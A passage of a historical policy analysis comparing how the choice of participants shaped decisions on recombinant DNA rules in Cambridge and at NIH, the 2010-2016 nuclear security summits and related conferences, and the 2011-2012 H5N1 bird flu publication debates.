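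Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the nine people Sullivan chose, including a former mayor, a former councillor, a structural engineer and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors. Sullivan called them laymen. None was a molecular biologist, but the chairman was the city's health commissioner, another member was a public health nurse, and a third was a doctor certified in infectious diseases. The board therefore had a larger share of infectious disease specialists than Asilomar. Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, who later wrote the history of the controversy, was also a member. Scheffler describes him as aligned with Science for the People, so the critics had at least one sympathiser on the board.

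The board met twice a week for about four months, though its deadline was two, according to Cambridge Day, which counts only seven board members. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They ran the proceedings like a trial in which scientists had to prove the research safe "beyond all reasonable doubt", a stricter standard than anyone at Asilomar had set.

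The board unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under the guidelines that NIH had issued in June 1976, with some additions. In February 1977 the council voted 9 to 0 to make almost all of the board's recommendations law. Even Vellucci voted in favour, though he had earlier demanded a "100 per cent guarantee" of safety.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whereas the NIH guidelines at first bound only NIH-funded researchers. Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff. Experiments at P3 had to use bacteria and carriers of DNA that NIH had certified as sufficiently weakened. Laboratories had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and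 report any unusual illness among staff. The ordinance also required each university's safety committee to include a technician and an outsider acceptable to the city. A new city committee would review all proposals and inspect laboratories, and violators would face a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

Cambridge banned any experiment that NIH ranked as more hazardous than P3 work with weakened bacteria. If NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the city committee still had to approve it.

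Many of these additions protected laboratory workers and neighbours, or gave them a say. The Asilomar organisers had invited nobody to speak for either group. This is a reasonable sign that membership affected the choice of mitigations, although Sullivan had also told the board to study monitoring and accidents.

The Harvard Crimson calls the city's rules only slightly more stringent than NIH's, while *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) calls the ordinance the most restrictive in the United States. Both can be right, since few other cities had any rules at all. David Baltimore, one of the Asilomar organisers, complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work that NIH allowed, and added, "We need to be cloning now." Two other scientists, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, disagreed about the research but both praised the board, The Harvard Crimson reported.

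The board members thought their membership mattered because, as they wrote, they had never worried about universities losing money or researchers if the city banned the work. They still reached nearly the same verdict as scientists who had good reason to worry about both, which suggests that self-interest had not badly distorted the scientists' judgment of laboratory hazards.

However, the two judgments were not independent. The board began with the scientists' rules and learned the subject largely from scientists, and according to Cambridge Day, supporters of the research had the more polished argument. Sullivan had also limited the board's scope to public health, and the board declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit. Residents had replaced biologists, but the question was almost as narrow as it had been at Asilomar. The case cannot show what the same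 nine people would have said if asked whether the research was worth doing.

It also does not show that lay people always say yes. In 1981 about 200 residents of neighbouring Somerville came to discuss a laboratory that a company called the Genetics Institute planned to build there. One of its founders offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. Scheffler writes that the city's aldermen would not issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a complete ban, so the company looked elsewhere. The residents had chosen to attend, and they had not heard 75 hours of testimony. They were also judging a business, in a city with no recombinant DNA research. Any of these differences could explain the result.

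By 1979 the Cambridge city committee had lost so many members that it could not enforce the city's safety rules. The council had also accidentally repealed those rules in 1978, which the city discovered only when Biogen, a biotechnology company, asked about opening a laboratory there.

### Falmouth: specialists in gut infection

Much of the fear about recombinant DNA concerned *E. coli*, the gut bacterium that usually carried it. If an altered form could settle in people, a laboratory accident might cause an epidemic. Most researchers used a strain called K12, which had lived in laboratories for decades. They generally believed it could no longer survive outside the laboratory. But K12 could exchange genes with other bacteria, which made it both useful and worrying.

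An accident could therefore cause harm in at least two ways. K12 might settle in someone's gut, make people ill and spread. Or it might die within days, but only after passing its new DNA to the ordinary *E. coli* already living there, which survive much better.

Few of the experimenters were trained to judge either possibility. Peterson quotes Norton Zinder, a signer of the 1974 letter, who recalled that most early researchers came from biochemistry or molecular biology and had "very little microbiological training". Ephraim Anderson's question at Asilomar had exposed this lack of training.

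In June 1977 NIH sponsored a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, that brought in the missing specialists. Sherwood Gorbach, a Tufts expert on intestinal infections, chaired a group of about 50, many of whom studied gut bacteria or the spread of disease. Sydney Brenner, who had been at Asilomar, also attended, according to a Wellcome Collection catalogue.

Gorbach reported to Fredrickson at NIH that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen. In tests on animals and human volunteers, K12 had failed to settle in the gut. Researchers had also deliberately given it genes known to help other bacteria cause disease, and had not managed to make it fully pathogenic. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium must survive the stomach, compete with the microbes already in the gut, damage its host and spread to other people. K12 was bad at most of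 this, and a stray piece of DNA was unlikely to supply everything it lacked.

People with different training had thus produced a lower estimate of the risk, but this does not by itself show that infection specialists are calmer than molecular biologists. Microbiologists had raised the first alarm in 1971, and by 1977 the participants had more data and a more precise question to answer.

Susan Wright objects to that precision in *Molecular Politics*. She argues that the participants came overwhelmingly from biomedical research, which had an interest in lighter rules, and that Gorbach's letter reported the one point on which they all agreed. They did not all agree about K12 passing DNA to wild strains, and some wrote to Fredrickson to say so. The letter circulated quickly, but the full proceedings did not appear until 1978. Within months of the meeting, scientists who had asked for the 1974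 pause were citing near-unanimous agreement among infection experts as a reason for changing their minds.

Wright's criticism does not undermine the finding about K12, but it shows that the finding covered less than people later claimed. As at Asilomar, much depended on who wrote the text. The stakes were high because Congress was considering laws to regulate the research. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

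### How the guidelines loosened

NIH's advisory committee met to consider revising the rules in May 1977, a month before the Falmouth meeting, according to the chronology in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson 1982). Falmouth did not start the relaxation of the rules, but it gave the committee a strong argument for a course it was already considering.

| Date | Change to the federal guidelines |
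|---|---|
| December 1978 | A revised version took effect, with a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Containment fell for some K12 experiments, and many researchers had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Containment fell for additional host cells |
| July 1981 | Research with K12 and a few other hosts became exempt |
| April 1982 | The rules stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, and certain experiments still needed prior review |

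About 80% of studies used K12, so the changes of 1980 and 1981 affected most of the field. The later changes also applied to hosts that the Falmouth finding did not cover. Opponents of the K12 exemption cited less reassuring evidence from Stuart Levy, who found that supposedly disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than predicted.

### Public members join the NIH committee

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had drafted the NIH guidelines, consisted almost entirely of biomedical researchers at first. Biologists still disagreed about how strict the guidelines should be. When one subcommittee wrote a draft in 1975, other biologists organised a petition calling it too weak, and a second subcommittee, with only one member of the first, revised it. The wider group that Fredrickson consulted in February 1976 included, according to Peterson, a judge, a consumer advocate,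 a student and a laboratory technician, but they were commenting on a draft that scientists had already written. The committee itself added a political scientist and a bioethicist that year.

A bigger change came when Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, ordered NIH to add more non-scientists to the committee. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested, fearing that lay members would not understand the issues. On 29 December 1978 the committee gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.

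The first relaxation took effect a week before they arrived, so they could not have caused it, and they did not stop the later ones. In 1981 Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. A working group rejected the voluntary part, but the full committee then published a proposal much closer to Baltimore's. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, proposed an alternative that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. In February 1982 the committee chose her version by 17 votes to 3.

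The six public members' votes weren't needed to keep the rules mandatory. The motion would still have passed if six of its supporters had voted the other way, and Gottesman was herself a molecular biologist. The safety record better explains why the rules were generally loosened. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that laboratory research had proved generally safe by 1982. Given that record, a committee of any composition would probably have loosened the rules. Berg's fear looks misplaced, as does any hope that six outsiders would make the committee markedly stricter.

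The reform may have changed what the committee discussed more than how it voted. Under the 1978 guidelines, NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in open session. In June 1982 the members considered whether to forbid the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, a subject that Baltimore had ruled out of discussion at Asilomar. They declined to add the ban because they thought the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, though, a nondecision had become a decision, and the public procedure probably contributed at least as much to that change as the new members did.

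## The nuclear security summits, 2010 to 2016: a host government chooses states

The organisers of Asilomar invited scientists individually, and James Sullivan picked nine residents of Cambridge. The hosts of the nuclear security summits chose which states to invite, and each state decided whom to send and what to say.

In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama proposed the first summit. He called nuclear terrorism "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security", according to Kile's *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation* (2011), and wanted governments to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. National leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

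The summits aimed to keep terrorists from getting the material for a bomb, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium (uranium processed to concentrate the isotope that splits most easily). Laura Holgate, who worked on the summits at the White House, explains the reasoning in an essay in Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018). Terrorists lack the large and expensive industry needed to produce either material. Building a crude bomb from stolen material is much easier, because terrorists do not need a small, safe or reliable weapon and could deliver a big one by truck. So the best defence is to guard the material or get rid of it. More than 50 countries once held some, often as fuel for research reactors. Governments regarded its protection as their own business, and they were not subject to binding international rules or inspections on how well they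 protected it.

### From 25 states to 53

The White House first considered inviting about 25 states, Holgate and her colleague Gary Samore said in interviews for Matchett's *The controversial legacy of the Nuclear Security Summit* (2018). By December 2009 it had invited 43, according to Charnysh's *Work on Nuclear Security Summit Progresses*. Forty-seven states, including the United States, took part the following April. Azerbaijan, Denmark, Gabon, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania joined them in Seoul, bringing the total to 53, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*.

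Officials gave different accounts of how states were chosen. Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department told Charnysh that the criteria included a state's nuclear material, its fuel facilities, its part in international agreements and its region. The day before the first summit, Holgate told reporters that the White House wanted a representative group and had looked for different regions, states with and without nuclear weapons, and large and small nuclear programmes (Rhodes, McFaul and Holgate, *Press Briefing on the President's Bilateral Meetings*). But Samore told Matchett that the aim was to focus "on the countries that really count", because only a few states mattered for nuclear security.

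Samore's principle alone would have produced a short list. The list grew largely because officials worried about how exclusion would look, and both Samore and Holgate said they added states to head off criticism. Holgate said a diverse list better explained why the summit was not open to everyone. In her essay, she adds that other countries would see agreements among a diverse group as more legitimate than statements by a like-minded one. The guests were therefore supposed to represent about 140 states that had not chosen them.

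The White House limited the guest list because its officials expected a very large meeting to be slow and open to spoilers, invitees who block agreement or pull the discussion off its subject. It chose not to invite Iran, North Korea and Syria, which it considered in breach of their international obligations, according to Diehl and Humphrey in *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit*. William Tobey, a former American non-proliferation official, defended this policy in *Planning for Success at the 2012 Seoul Nuclear Security Summit* (Tobey 2011). He thought either Iran or North Korea could wreck the consensus, and that inviting them might seem to condone nuclear work that violated United Nations resolutions. South Korea offered the North a seat in Seoul if it showed a commitment to give up its nuclear weapons, but the North quickly refused.

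The host could also use an invitation as a bargaining chip. The White House left out Belarus in 2010 after its president, Alexander Lukashenko, declared that he would keep the country's highly enriched uranium. Tobey writes that Belarus later sent part of the stock to Russia and agreed to give up the rest by 2012, and that South Korea then said it would invite Belarus to Seoul. However, Kim's *Fact Sheet* (2012) on the Seoul summit does not list Belarus as a participant. If excluding a state can get uranium moved, exclusion may be useful even when that state would have done no harm at the summit.

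### Armenia but not Uzbekistan

In *Nuclear Security Summit opens in Washington*, the journalist Siddharth Varadarajan (2010) compared the first guest list with figures on nuclear power, uranium mining and stocks of highly enriched uranium, and found several choices that were hard to explain by any rule.

| Country | Nuclear connection, by Varadarajan's figures | 2010 summit | 2012 summit |
|---|---|---|---|
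| Armenia | 370 megawatts of nuclear power | Yes | Yes |
| Georgia | No nuclear programme to speak of | Yes | Yes |
| Romania | Nearly 1,500 megawatts; 10–100 kg of highly enriched uranium | No | Yes |
| Hungary | Four reactors; 10–100 kg of highly enriched uranium | No | Yes |
| Bulgaria | Two reactors; 10–100 kg of highly enriched uranium | No | No |
| Uzbekistan | 100–1,000 kg of highly enriched uranium | No | No |
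| Niger and Namibia | Together nearly 18% of the world's mined uranium | No | No |

There are plausible reasons for some of these choices. Georgia had no reactors, but smugglers used it. Its security forces had just caught a group trying to sell 18 grams of highly enriched uranium, according to Kile, and its president described a sting operation to the other leaders at the summit. Romania may no longer have had any highly enriched uranium, since Diehl and Humphrey list it among the places from which the United States had removed such material in the previous year. Niger and Namibia mine uranium, but it can't be used in a bomb until it is enriched.

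Uzbekistan is the hardest omission to defend. Jenkins had named possession of weapons-usable material as a criterion for invitation, and Uzbekistan held enough for between 4 and 40 bombs. That estimate assumes about 25 kilograms per bomb, based on official figures that the material removed during the summit years came to more than 3.8 tonnes, enough for over 150 weapons. Holgate admitted at her briefing that there was "no magic to the process" of choosing countries.

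The participating states estimated that they controlled almost 98 per cent of the world's nuclear material, so leaving other states out did little to reduce the amount of material the summits could deal with. The omissions did more to weaken the claim that the guest list followed a rule, since Bulgaria could reasonably ask why neighbouring Romania was at the Seoul summit and it was not.

### What the scope left out

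In July 2009, months before Charnysh reported the 43 invitations, the White House announced that the summit would deal with vulnerable nuclear material, smuggling and nuclear terrorism. A State Department announcement quoted in INSS's *The Nuclear Security Summit* left disarmament, the spread of weapons to more states and peaceful nuclear energy to other forums. Diehl and Humphrey suggest that Obama chose nuclear security because participants would not find it controversial.

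Holgate's briefing also includes an exchange in which the summit's subject helped to explain the guest list, rather than the other way round. A reporter asked why the White House had not invited Azerbaijan, which had a lot of nuclear waste, and Holgate replied that the summit was not really about waste.

Even within nuclear security, the summits dealt almost entirely with civilian material. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) put the world's weapon-usable material at roughly 2,000 tonnes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group that works on securing such material, estimated the military share at 83 per cent in *Bridging Military Nuclear Materials Gap* and 85 per cent in its *Non-Paper*. By either estimate, about 1,700 tonnes got little attention. The Intercept's *Obama's Nuclear Security Summit Overlooks 98 Percent of the World's Bomb-Ready Uranium* (2016) put the military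 share of highly enriched uranium alone at 97 to 98 per cent. The shares probably differ because much civilian material is plutonium from reactor fuel.

There was a case for starting with civilian material, even though it was the smaller part. Kim notes that many civilian sites had weaker security than military ones, so a thief would presumably target a site such as a university reactor first. But military sites can have lapses too, and the participants made little progress on them. In 2014 they reaffirmed that states had a duty to secure all nuclear material, including material in weapons. In 2016 they took no new steps on military stocks, according to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*.

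A longer guest list would probably not have changed this. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only North Korea was missing from the first three summits. The states that owned nearly all the military material were therefore already there, and they did not want to discuss it. Holgate adds that organisations open to every state have done no better. Fewer than ten countries have military material, and the rest have not managed to say precisely what they expect of those countries.

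Inviting nuclear-armed states may even have narrowed the agenda. In 2010 the participants' texts did not name the proposed treaty to stop production of material for bombs, which Pakistan was keeping from being negotiated, or the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had granted India a controversial exemption. Both countries had been invited. Diehl and Humphrey present the omissions as a way of avoiding controversy, which fits what Bachrach and Baratz called the rule of anticipated reactions. Obama did raise the treaty with Pakistan's prime minister, but in a private meeting on the eve of the summit. The treaty would have been easier to mention if Pakistan had been absent, but discussing it would have been much less useful because Pakistan was the country that had to be persuaded.

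Governments made some of the biggest decisions about military material alongside the summit. On its second day, the American and Russian foreign ministers signed an agreement under which each country would dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, far more than the summits ever removed. The two governments could settle this without consulting the other 45. Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016.

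In Seoul the leaders added two subjects to the agenda. One was the security of radioactive sources, such as those used in hospitals, which terrorists could combine with ordinary explosives to make a "dirty bomb" that spreads contamination. The other was the overlap between nuclear security and nuclear safety. The Fukushima disaster a year earlier had shown what could happen when a plant lost its cooling, and terrorists might try to cause the same thing deliberately. Kim reports that the United States and South Korea disagreed over including safety, and that South Korea got its way.

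Forty-seven of the 53 participants had also attended the first summit, so the six newcomers probably don't explain the wider agenda. The change of host and a nuclear accident in a country neighboring the new host are much better explanations.

### Gift baskets

Every summit ended with a communiqué, a closing statement that all the participants had to accept. Tobey thought this guaranteed that the least ambitious state would set the standard. The 2010 text, for instance, committed governments to promote measures to secure plutonium and highly enriched uranium "as appropriate", which let each one decide what was appropriate. Tobey suggested letting two-thirds or three-quarters of the participants adopt a text over the objections of the rest.

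The White House also got around the problem in 2010 by asking each leader to bring a "house gift", a promise about what their own country would do. About 30 did so. Some governments announced things they had already planned, but Tobey thought even these promises often speeded up the work.

From 2012, groups of states also made joint promises, known as gift baskets. One or more governments drafted a commitment and looked for others to sign it. The signatories announced it at the summit and reported on it later. Governments that disliked it did not sign, but they could not block it. For example, Belgium, France, South Korea and the United States promised to develop a fuel that would let research reactors run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb. Thirty-one states promised to protect sensitive nuclear information.

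The most ambitious gift basket came in 2014, when the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States drafted a statement committing its signatories to meet the aims of the international recommendations on nuclear security. The recommendations were voluntary, but a government could make them binding at home by writing them into national law. Thirty-two other states signed. Russia did not, and under a consensus rule it could have blocked the statement. China and India joined two years later.

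At the last summit, all but three states joined at least one gift basket or joint statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security*. Gift baskets also let guests raise subjects that the host had excluded. Matchett reports that Brazil and Egypt were among the sponsors of one on disarmament concerns. This suggests that the choice of guests had some influence of its own. But the rules limited that influence, because states that disagreed did not have to sign, and the nuclear-armed states could ignore the gift basket.

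### How much material the summits removed

In 2016, Obama told the leaders that they had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries (remarks reprinted by govinfo, 2016). *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Arms Control Association) credits the summits with a much lower amount, more than 1,500 kilograms.

According to *NSS At A Glance*, the larger figure covers removals from 2009 onwards, starting a year before the first summit. It also includes removals by the United States and its partners in general. American programmes to collect such material had existed since the 1990s. In February 2010, an American team collected 18 kilograms from Chile, two months before the Chilean delegation arrived in Washington.

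The summits gave governments a deadline. American officials had been negotiating with Ukraine over its highly enriched uranium for more than ten years, according to Diehl and Humphrey. At the 2010 summit, Ukraine promised to give the uranium up by the end of 2012, and it had done so by the time the leaders met in Seoul. When Russian forces entered Crimea two years later, there was no bomb material left in Ukraine to seize.

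Even 3.8 tonnes is only about a fifth of one per cent of the world's weapon-usable material, or roughly one per cent of the civilian part. But for preventing terrorism, the number of places a thief could steal it from matters more than the tonnage. By 2018 only 22 countries still had such material, and Kutchesfahani and colleagues found that at least eight participating states had got rid of their last stocks during the summit years. The number of national commitments is a much less useful measure. The White House counted about 350 over the four summits, while Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted more than 935.

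Participants had also urged each other to ratify a 2005 amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. The original treaty dealt with civilian material in transit between countries, and the amendment extended it to domestic storage and use. The amendment came into force in May 2016. By 2018, 116 states had accepted it, including 47 of the 53 that had taken part in the summits. The other 69 had never attended one, but they were evidently willing to adopt a measure that the summits promoted, at least when it was a treaty open to them all.

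### "In Vienna we cannot mention the Nuclear Security Summit"

Much of the permanent work on nuclear security takes place at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which then had about 170 member states. Summit participants wanted the other members to take up what they had agreed, so several governments submitted their gift baskets to the agency as information circulars, which states outside the summits could also sign.

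Matchett found that only one of the three major circulars had been signed by any excluded state. The circular most closely linked to the summits had the best-documented recruitment drive but the least success among states outside them. Officials who worked on it wrote that some countries hesitated because it came from the summits. In 2018 Norway held a conference on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium, the subject of another circular, and deliberately presented the conference as separate from the summits.

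Rafael Grossi, an Argentine ambassador who had been a senior official at the agency, told a meeting of non-governmental groups in 2016 that "in Vienna we cannot mention the Nuclear Security Summit", because a delegation that was "not invited to the club" would object. Several states kept any reference to the summits out of the agency's statements. Three diplomats, including Holgate, who was by then an ambassador in Vienna, indicated that resentment over the summits had made their work harder.

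Matchett supports this by comparing members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing states. Members that had attended the summits, such as Egypt and Brazil, avoided strong criticism, while excluded members led it. The White House may have preferred to invite governments that were already friendlier, so the invitations may not explain all of the difference. But Egypt and Brazil were not especially compliant, as their gift basket on disarmament shows.

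Holgate herself gives less weight to exclusion. She lists "residual resentments" about it as one cause of the slow progress after 2016, along with different views of the threat, the lack of disarmament, arguments over the agency's budget and Russian opposition. When ministers met at the IAEA in December 2016, she writes, the familiar disputes over money, military material and disarmament were essentially between countries that had been most active in the summits. Some participants were also slow to sign the circulars. Switzerland, which had attended since 2010, subscribed to the one based on the ambitious 2014 gift basket only in 2020, according to the IAEA, so failure to sign is weak evidence of resentment. The objections to the summits' name are better evidence, because it is hard to see why else the delegations would have objected.

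Holgate estimated that only about ten more states would have come if the invitations had been entirely open. Matchett concludes that the exclusions were less necessary and less useful than the organisers thought. The communiqués were already vague, so ten more governments could hardly have weakened them much, and the gift baskets did not need everyone's consent. She would have preferred opt-in membership, open to any state that accepts a set of principles.

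Her argument is convincing for Portugal or Bulgaria. It is weaker for Iran, whose presence might have turned the leaders' attention to a dispute they could not settle there, and she accepts that the organisers had a functional reason to leave Iran out. Holgate's figure is also a hypothetical estimate, but if it is roughly right, most of the 140 or so uninvited states would have stayed at home anyway, and the organisers offended them for very little gain.

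The organisers eventually moved closer to Matchett's position. In 2016, 40 of the participants set up a Contact Group of officials to continue the work. According to a joint statement in the govinfo archive, they welcomed all countries that shared the group's goals.

### Iran's conference and Russia's absence

Iran was not invited to the first summit. A week before it began, Iranian officials said that countries left out of the meeting would not be bound by its outcome. They also announced a conference in Tehran on 17 and 18 April 2010, titled "Nuclear Energy for Everyone, Nuclear Arms for No One". According to Diehl and Humphrey, the officials said they had invited 60 countries and that China had agreed to attend. The conference title named two of the subjects that Obama had left to other forums. Schattschneider would have expected an excluded country to respond this way.

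In November 2014 Russia's Foreign Ministry announced that it would not help prepare the last summit. It objected that the five working groups writing plans for the United Nations, the IAEA and three other international bodies were "formed arbitrarily and with limited membership" (Reif and Horner, 2014, *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting*). A Russian official, Mikhail Ulyanov, later explained that each state could join only one group, while the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, as past hosts, could follow all five. He added that uninvited countries could see the plans as an attempt by a small group to impose its agenda on much larger organisations (translated in MEMRI, 2016, *Russia Boycotts U.S.-Hosted Nuclear Security Summit*).

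This described a real problem fairly, and excluded states were saying similar things in Vienna. It was probably not the only reason for Russia's decision. Relations with the United States had collapsed over Ukraine, and Kenneth Luongo, a former American official, told Reif and Horner that Russia had been winding down nuclear cooperation since 2013. Interfax's *Russia to take no part in Nuclear Security Summit in Washington* (2016) reported that the Foreign Ministry also explained the decision by saying the summits had exhausted their political agenda.

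The host did not choose Russia's absence in 2016, so it offers a rough test of how far the guests shaped the agenda. Russia had the world's largest stock of nuclear material and had been free to veto any communiqué. If its veto had been the main obstacle, the other 52 states should have gone further without Russia. They did adopt the five plans to which Russia had objected, but those plans were voluntary and had been in preparation before it left. There was no change on military material, where one might have expected the most. Other nuclear-armed guests had their own reasons to avoid the subject, so removing one possible veto was not enough.

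### The humanitarian conferences and the ban treaty

During the summit years, Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference about what nuclear explosions do to people, in Oslo in March 2013, Nayarit in February 2014 and Vienna in December 2014. The hosts opened the conferences to all interested states, along with United Nations agencies, the Red Cross and campaign groups. Attendance rose from 127 states in Oslo to 158 in Vienna.

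Most nuclear-armed states chose to stay away. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China declined to go to Oslo, arguing that the conference would distract from practical steps towards disarmament. India and Pakistan attended all three conferences, and Britain and the United States attended the last.

The scope was also very different. Participants heard doctors, relief workers and scientists describe burns, radiation sickness and the famine that might follow a nuclear war. They concluded that no state or organisation could cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion. Better guards at reactors seemed inadequate if nobody could deal with the consequences, so the discussion turned towards a ban. The hosts could advance that discussion because each conference ended with a chair's summary, which did not need everyone's agreement. At the Vienna conference, Austria added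 a pledge to work for a legal prohibition, and other governments later endorsed the pledge.

In December 2016 the United Nations General Assembly voted to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. On 7 July 2017 the negotiators adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Netherlands, which had hosted the 2014 security summit and had American nuclear weapons on its soil, cast the only vote against. One such objection could have kept a sentence out of the communiqué at a nuclear security summit, but it could not stop the treaty because the negotiators decided by vote.

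The absence of opponents helped put the ban on the agenda, but several of them were absent because they saw where the agenda was heading. The hosts' purpose was also only part of the explanation. Norway's government changed in October 2013, and Norway later opposed the negotiations and stayed out of them. The discussion it had started continued without it because other participants wanted to go further and two of them were willing to host the next meetings.

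The treaty came into force in January 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its supporters argue that a ban can still make the weapons less acceptable and put pressure on banks, companies and allied governments. They also argue that it is fair to include countries that have no nuclear weapons and no seat at arms-control talks, since a nuclear war would harm their people too. They think it was better to invite every state, even if the nuclear-armed ones stayed away, because those states had attended other meetings for decades without agreeing to disarm. Opponents answer that the treaty does not remove any warheads, because only states without nuclear weapons have promised to go without them.

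The argument for the summits' narrower guest list is strongest when a particular owner of nuclear material has to act. A large majority in New York could not have removed the uranium from Ukraine without the Ukrainian government's agreement, which American officials had spent years seeking. The summit helped because it was small enough for Ukraine's president to meet Obama in person and announce a result. A narrow list works less well when the organisers later need the excluded states to follow the same rules. By then, as Matchett found, those states had a reason to refuse, and many already felt shut out of decisions about disarmament.

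## Consultations on dangerous pathogen research, 2011 to 2026

The nuclear security summits dealt with material that its owners could lock up, but nobody could take back the information in the two bird flu papers of 2011 once a journal had printed it. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had sent one paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin the other to *Nature*. The bird flu virus, H5N1, rarely infected people, but it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it.

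The papers were judged at three meetings between late 2011 and March 2012. The official texts in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) show that much besides the participants changed from one meeting to the next.

| | NSABB, late 2011 | WHO, February 2012 | NSABB, March 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | The standing board | 22 invited participants | The standing board, with 18 members voting |
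| Question | How much of the papers should the journals publish? | Who should see the findings, and what should happen to the viruses? | How much of the revised papers should the journals publish? |
| New information | The original papers | Unpublished data and explanations from the researchers | Revised papers, unpublished data on the virus in nature, a classified security briefing and a new federal policy |
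| Result | Unanimous: publish the conclusions without the methods and details | All but two participants: publish both papers in full, after a delay | Unanimous for publishing Kawaoka's paper; 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after clarifications |

### Two groups of 22

The NSABB is a standing board, so nobody chose its members with these papers in mind. In January 2012, 22 of them, all working in the United States, signed the article explaining the board's first recommendation. Sixteen listed a university or medical school as their address. The other six listed a biodefence institute, a research organisation, two companies, a health foundation and a foundation for the safety of healthcare workers. The signatories included Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, and Stuart Levy, who had supplied some of the less reassuring evidence about laboratory bacteria in the dispute over recombinant DNA.

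The members mainly feared deliberate misuse. Officials promised to set up a secure way to send the missing details to people who needed them for public health. The members called for another meeting like Asilomar and wrote that no small segment of government, science or society should settle the matter alone.

The WHO, by contrast, announced on 30 December 2011, seven weeks before the Geneva meeting, that such research had to continue under appropriate conditions. It also warned researchers not to undermine a new agreement under which countries share flu virus samples and receive some of the benefits in return. Sandman told CIDRAP News that the WHO's interest in protecting this fragile agreement would tend to turn the group against restrictions.

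The guest list matched that interest. Health officials from Indonesia, Vietnam and China joined the researchers, funders and journal editors, according to CIDRAP News' *Flu News Scan* (2012). Avian Flu Diary's *WHO Releases List of Participants* (2012) includes Indonesia's director-general of disease control. Indonesia had suffered more deaths from H5N1 than any other country, so he had good reason to want details that might help his staff recognise a dangerous strain. Only one of the participants CIDRAP News describes, Jerome Singh of South Africa, specialised in ethics and law.

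The WHO also kept the scope narrow by asking participants to find practical solutions for the two papers and the viruses, and not to debate the wider social concerns. The participants concluded that nobody could quickly build a system for deciding who should receive the missing details, let alone keep them secret afterwards. They also thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had omitted.

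Fouchier admitted the group was not very broad. "This was a group of experts on influenza research," he said in AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012), adding that the wider scientific community also needed a say. But a different group might well have reached the same conclusion about publication. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University biodefence expert, thought there was little to gain from restricting papers that many flu researchers had already seen, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. He considered it much more urgent to impose strict rules on the research itself. The Geneva participants agreed that authorities should urgently review safety conditions but left that task to a later group.

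Paul Keim, the NSABB's acting chair, was the only participant besides Fauci who did not support full publication. David Fidler, a law professor at Indiana University, told Scientific American that the meeting had therefore not broken the deadlock. Most participants had rejected the American position, but the Americans still held it.

The NSABB itself broke the deadlock in March by reversing its advice. A change of members can't explain the reversal. Eighteen members voted, and Fouchier's paper would still have had a majority of 12 to 10 if the other four signatories of the January article had all opposed it.

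The NSABB (2012) explained at the time that new information had changed its judgement of the risks and benefits. The majority now thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone to do harm, and that the details might help health officials track the virus. They also worried that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States withheld it. The six dissenters had the same papers and briefings, but they thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term and that surveillance systems were too weak to make much use of it. Gerald Epstein, a White House official, later gave a more practical reason for the reversal, recalling that the board had found legal and logistical barriers to withholding the details (NSABB, *Meeting Summary*, 2016).

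### Osterholm's complaint about the speakers

Michael Osterholm voted to publish Kawaoka's paper and against publishing Fouchier's. Two weeks later, *Science*'s news service published a leaked copy of his six-page letter to Amy Patterson of NIH. CIDRAP News, which his research centre publishes, summarised the letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012).

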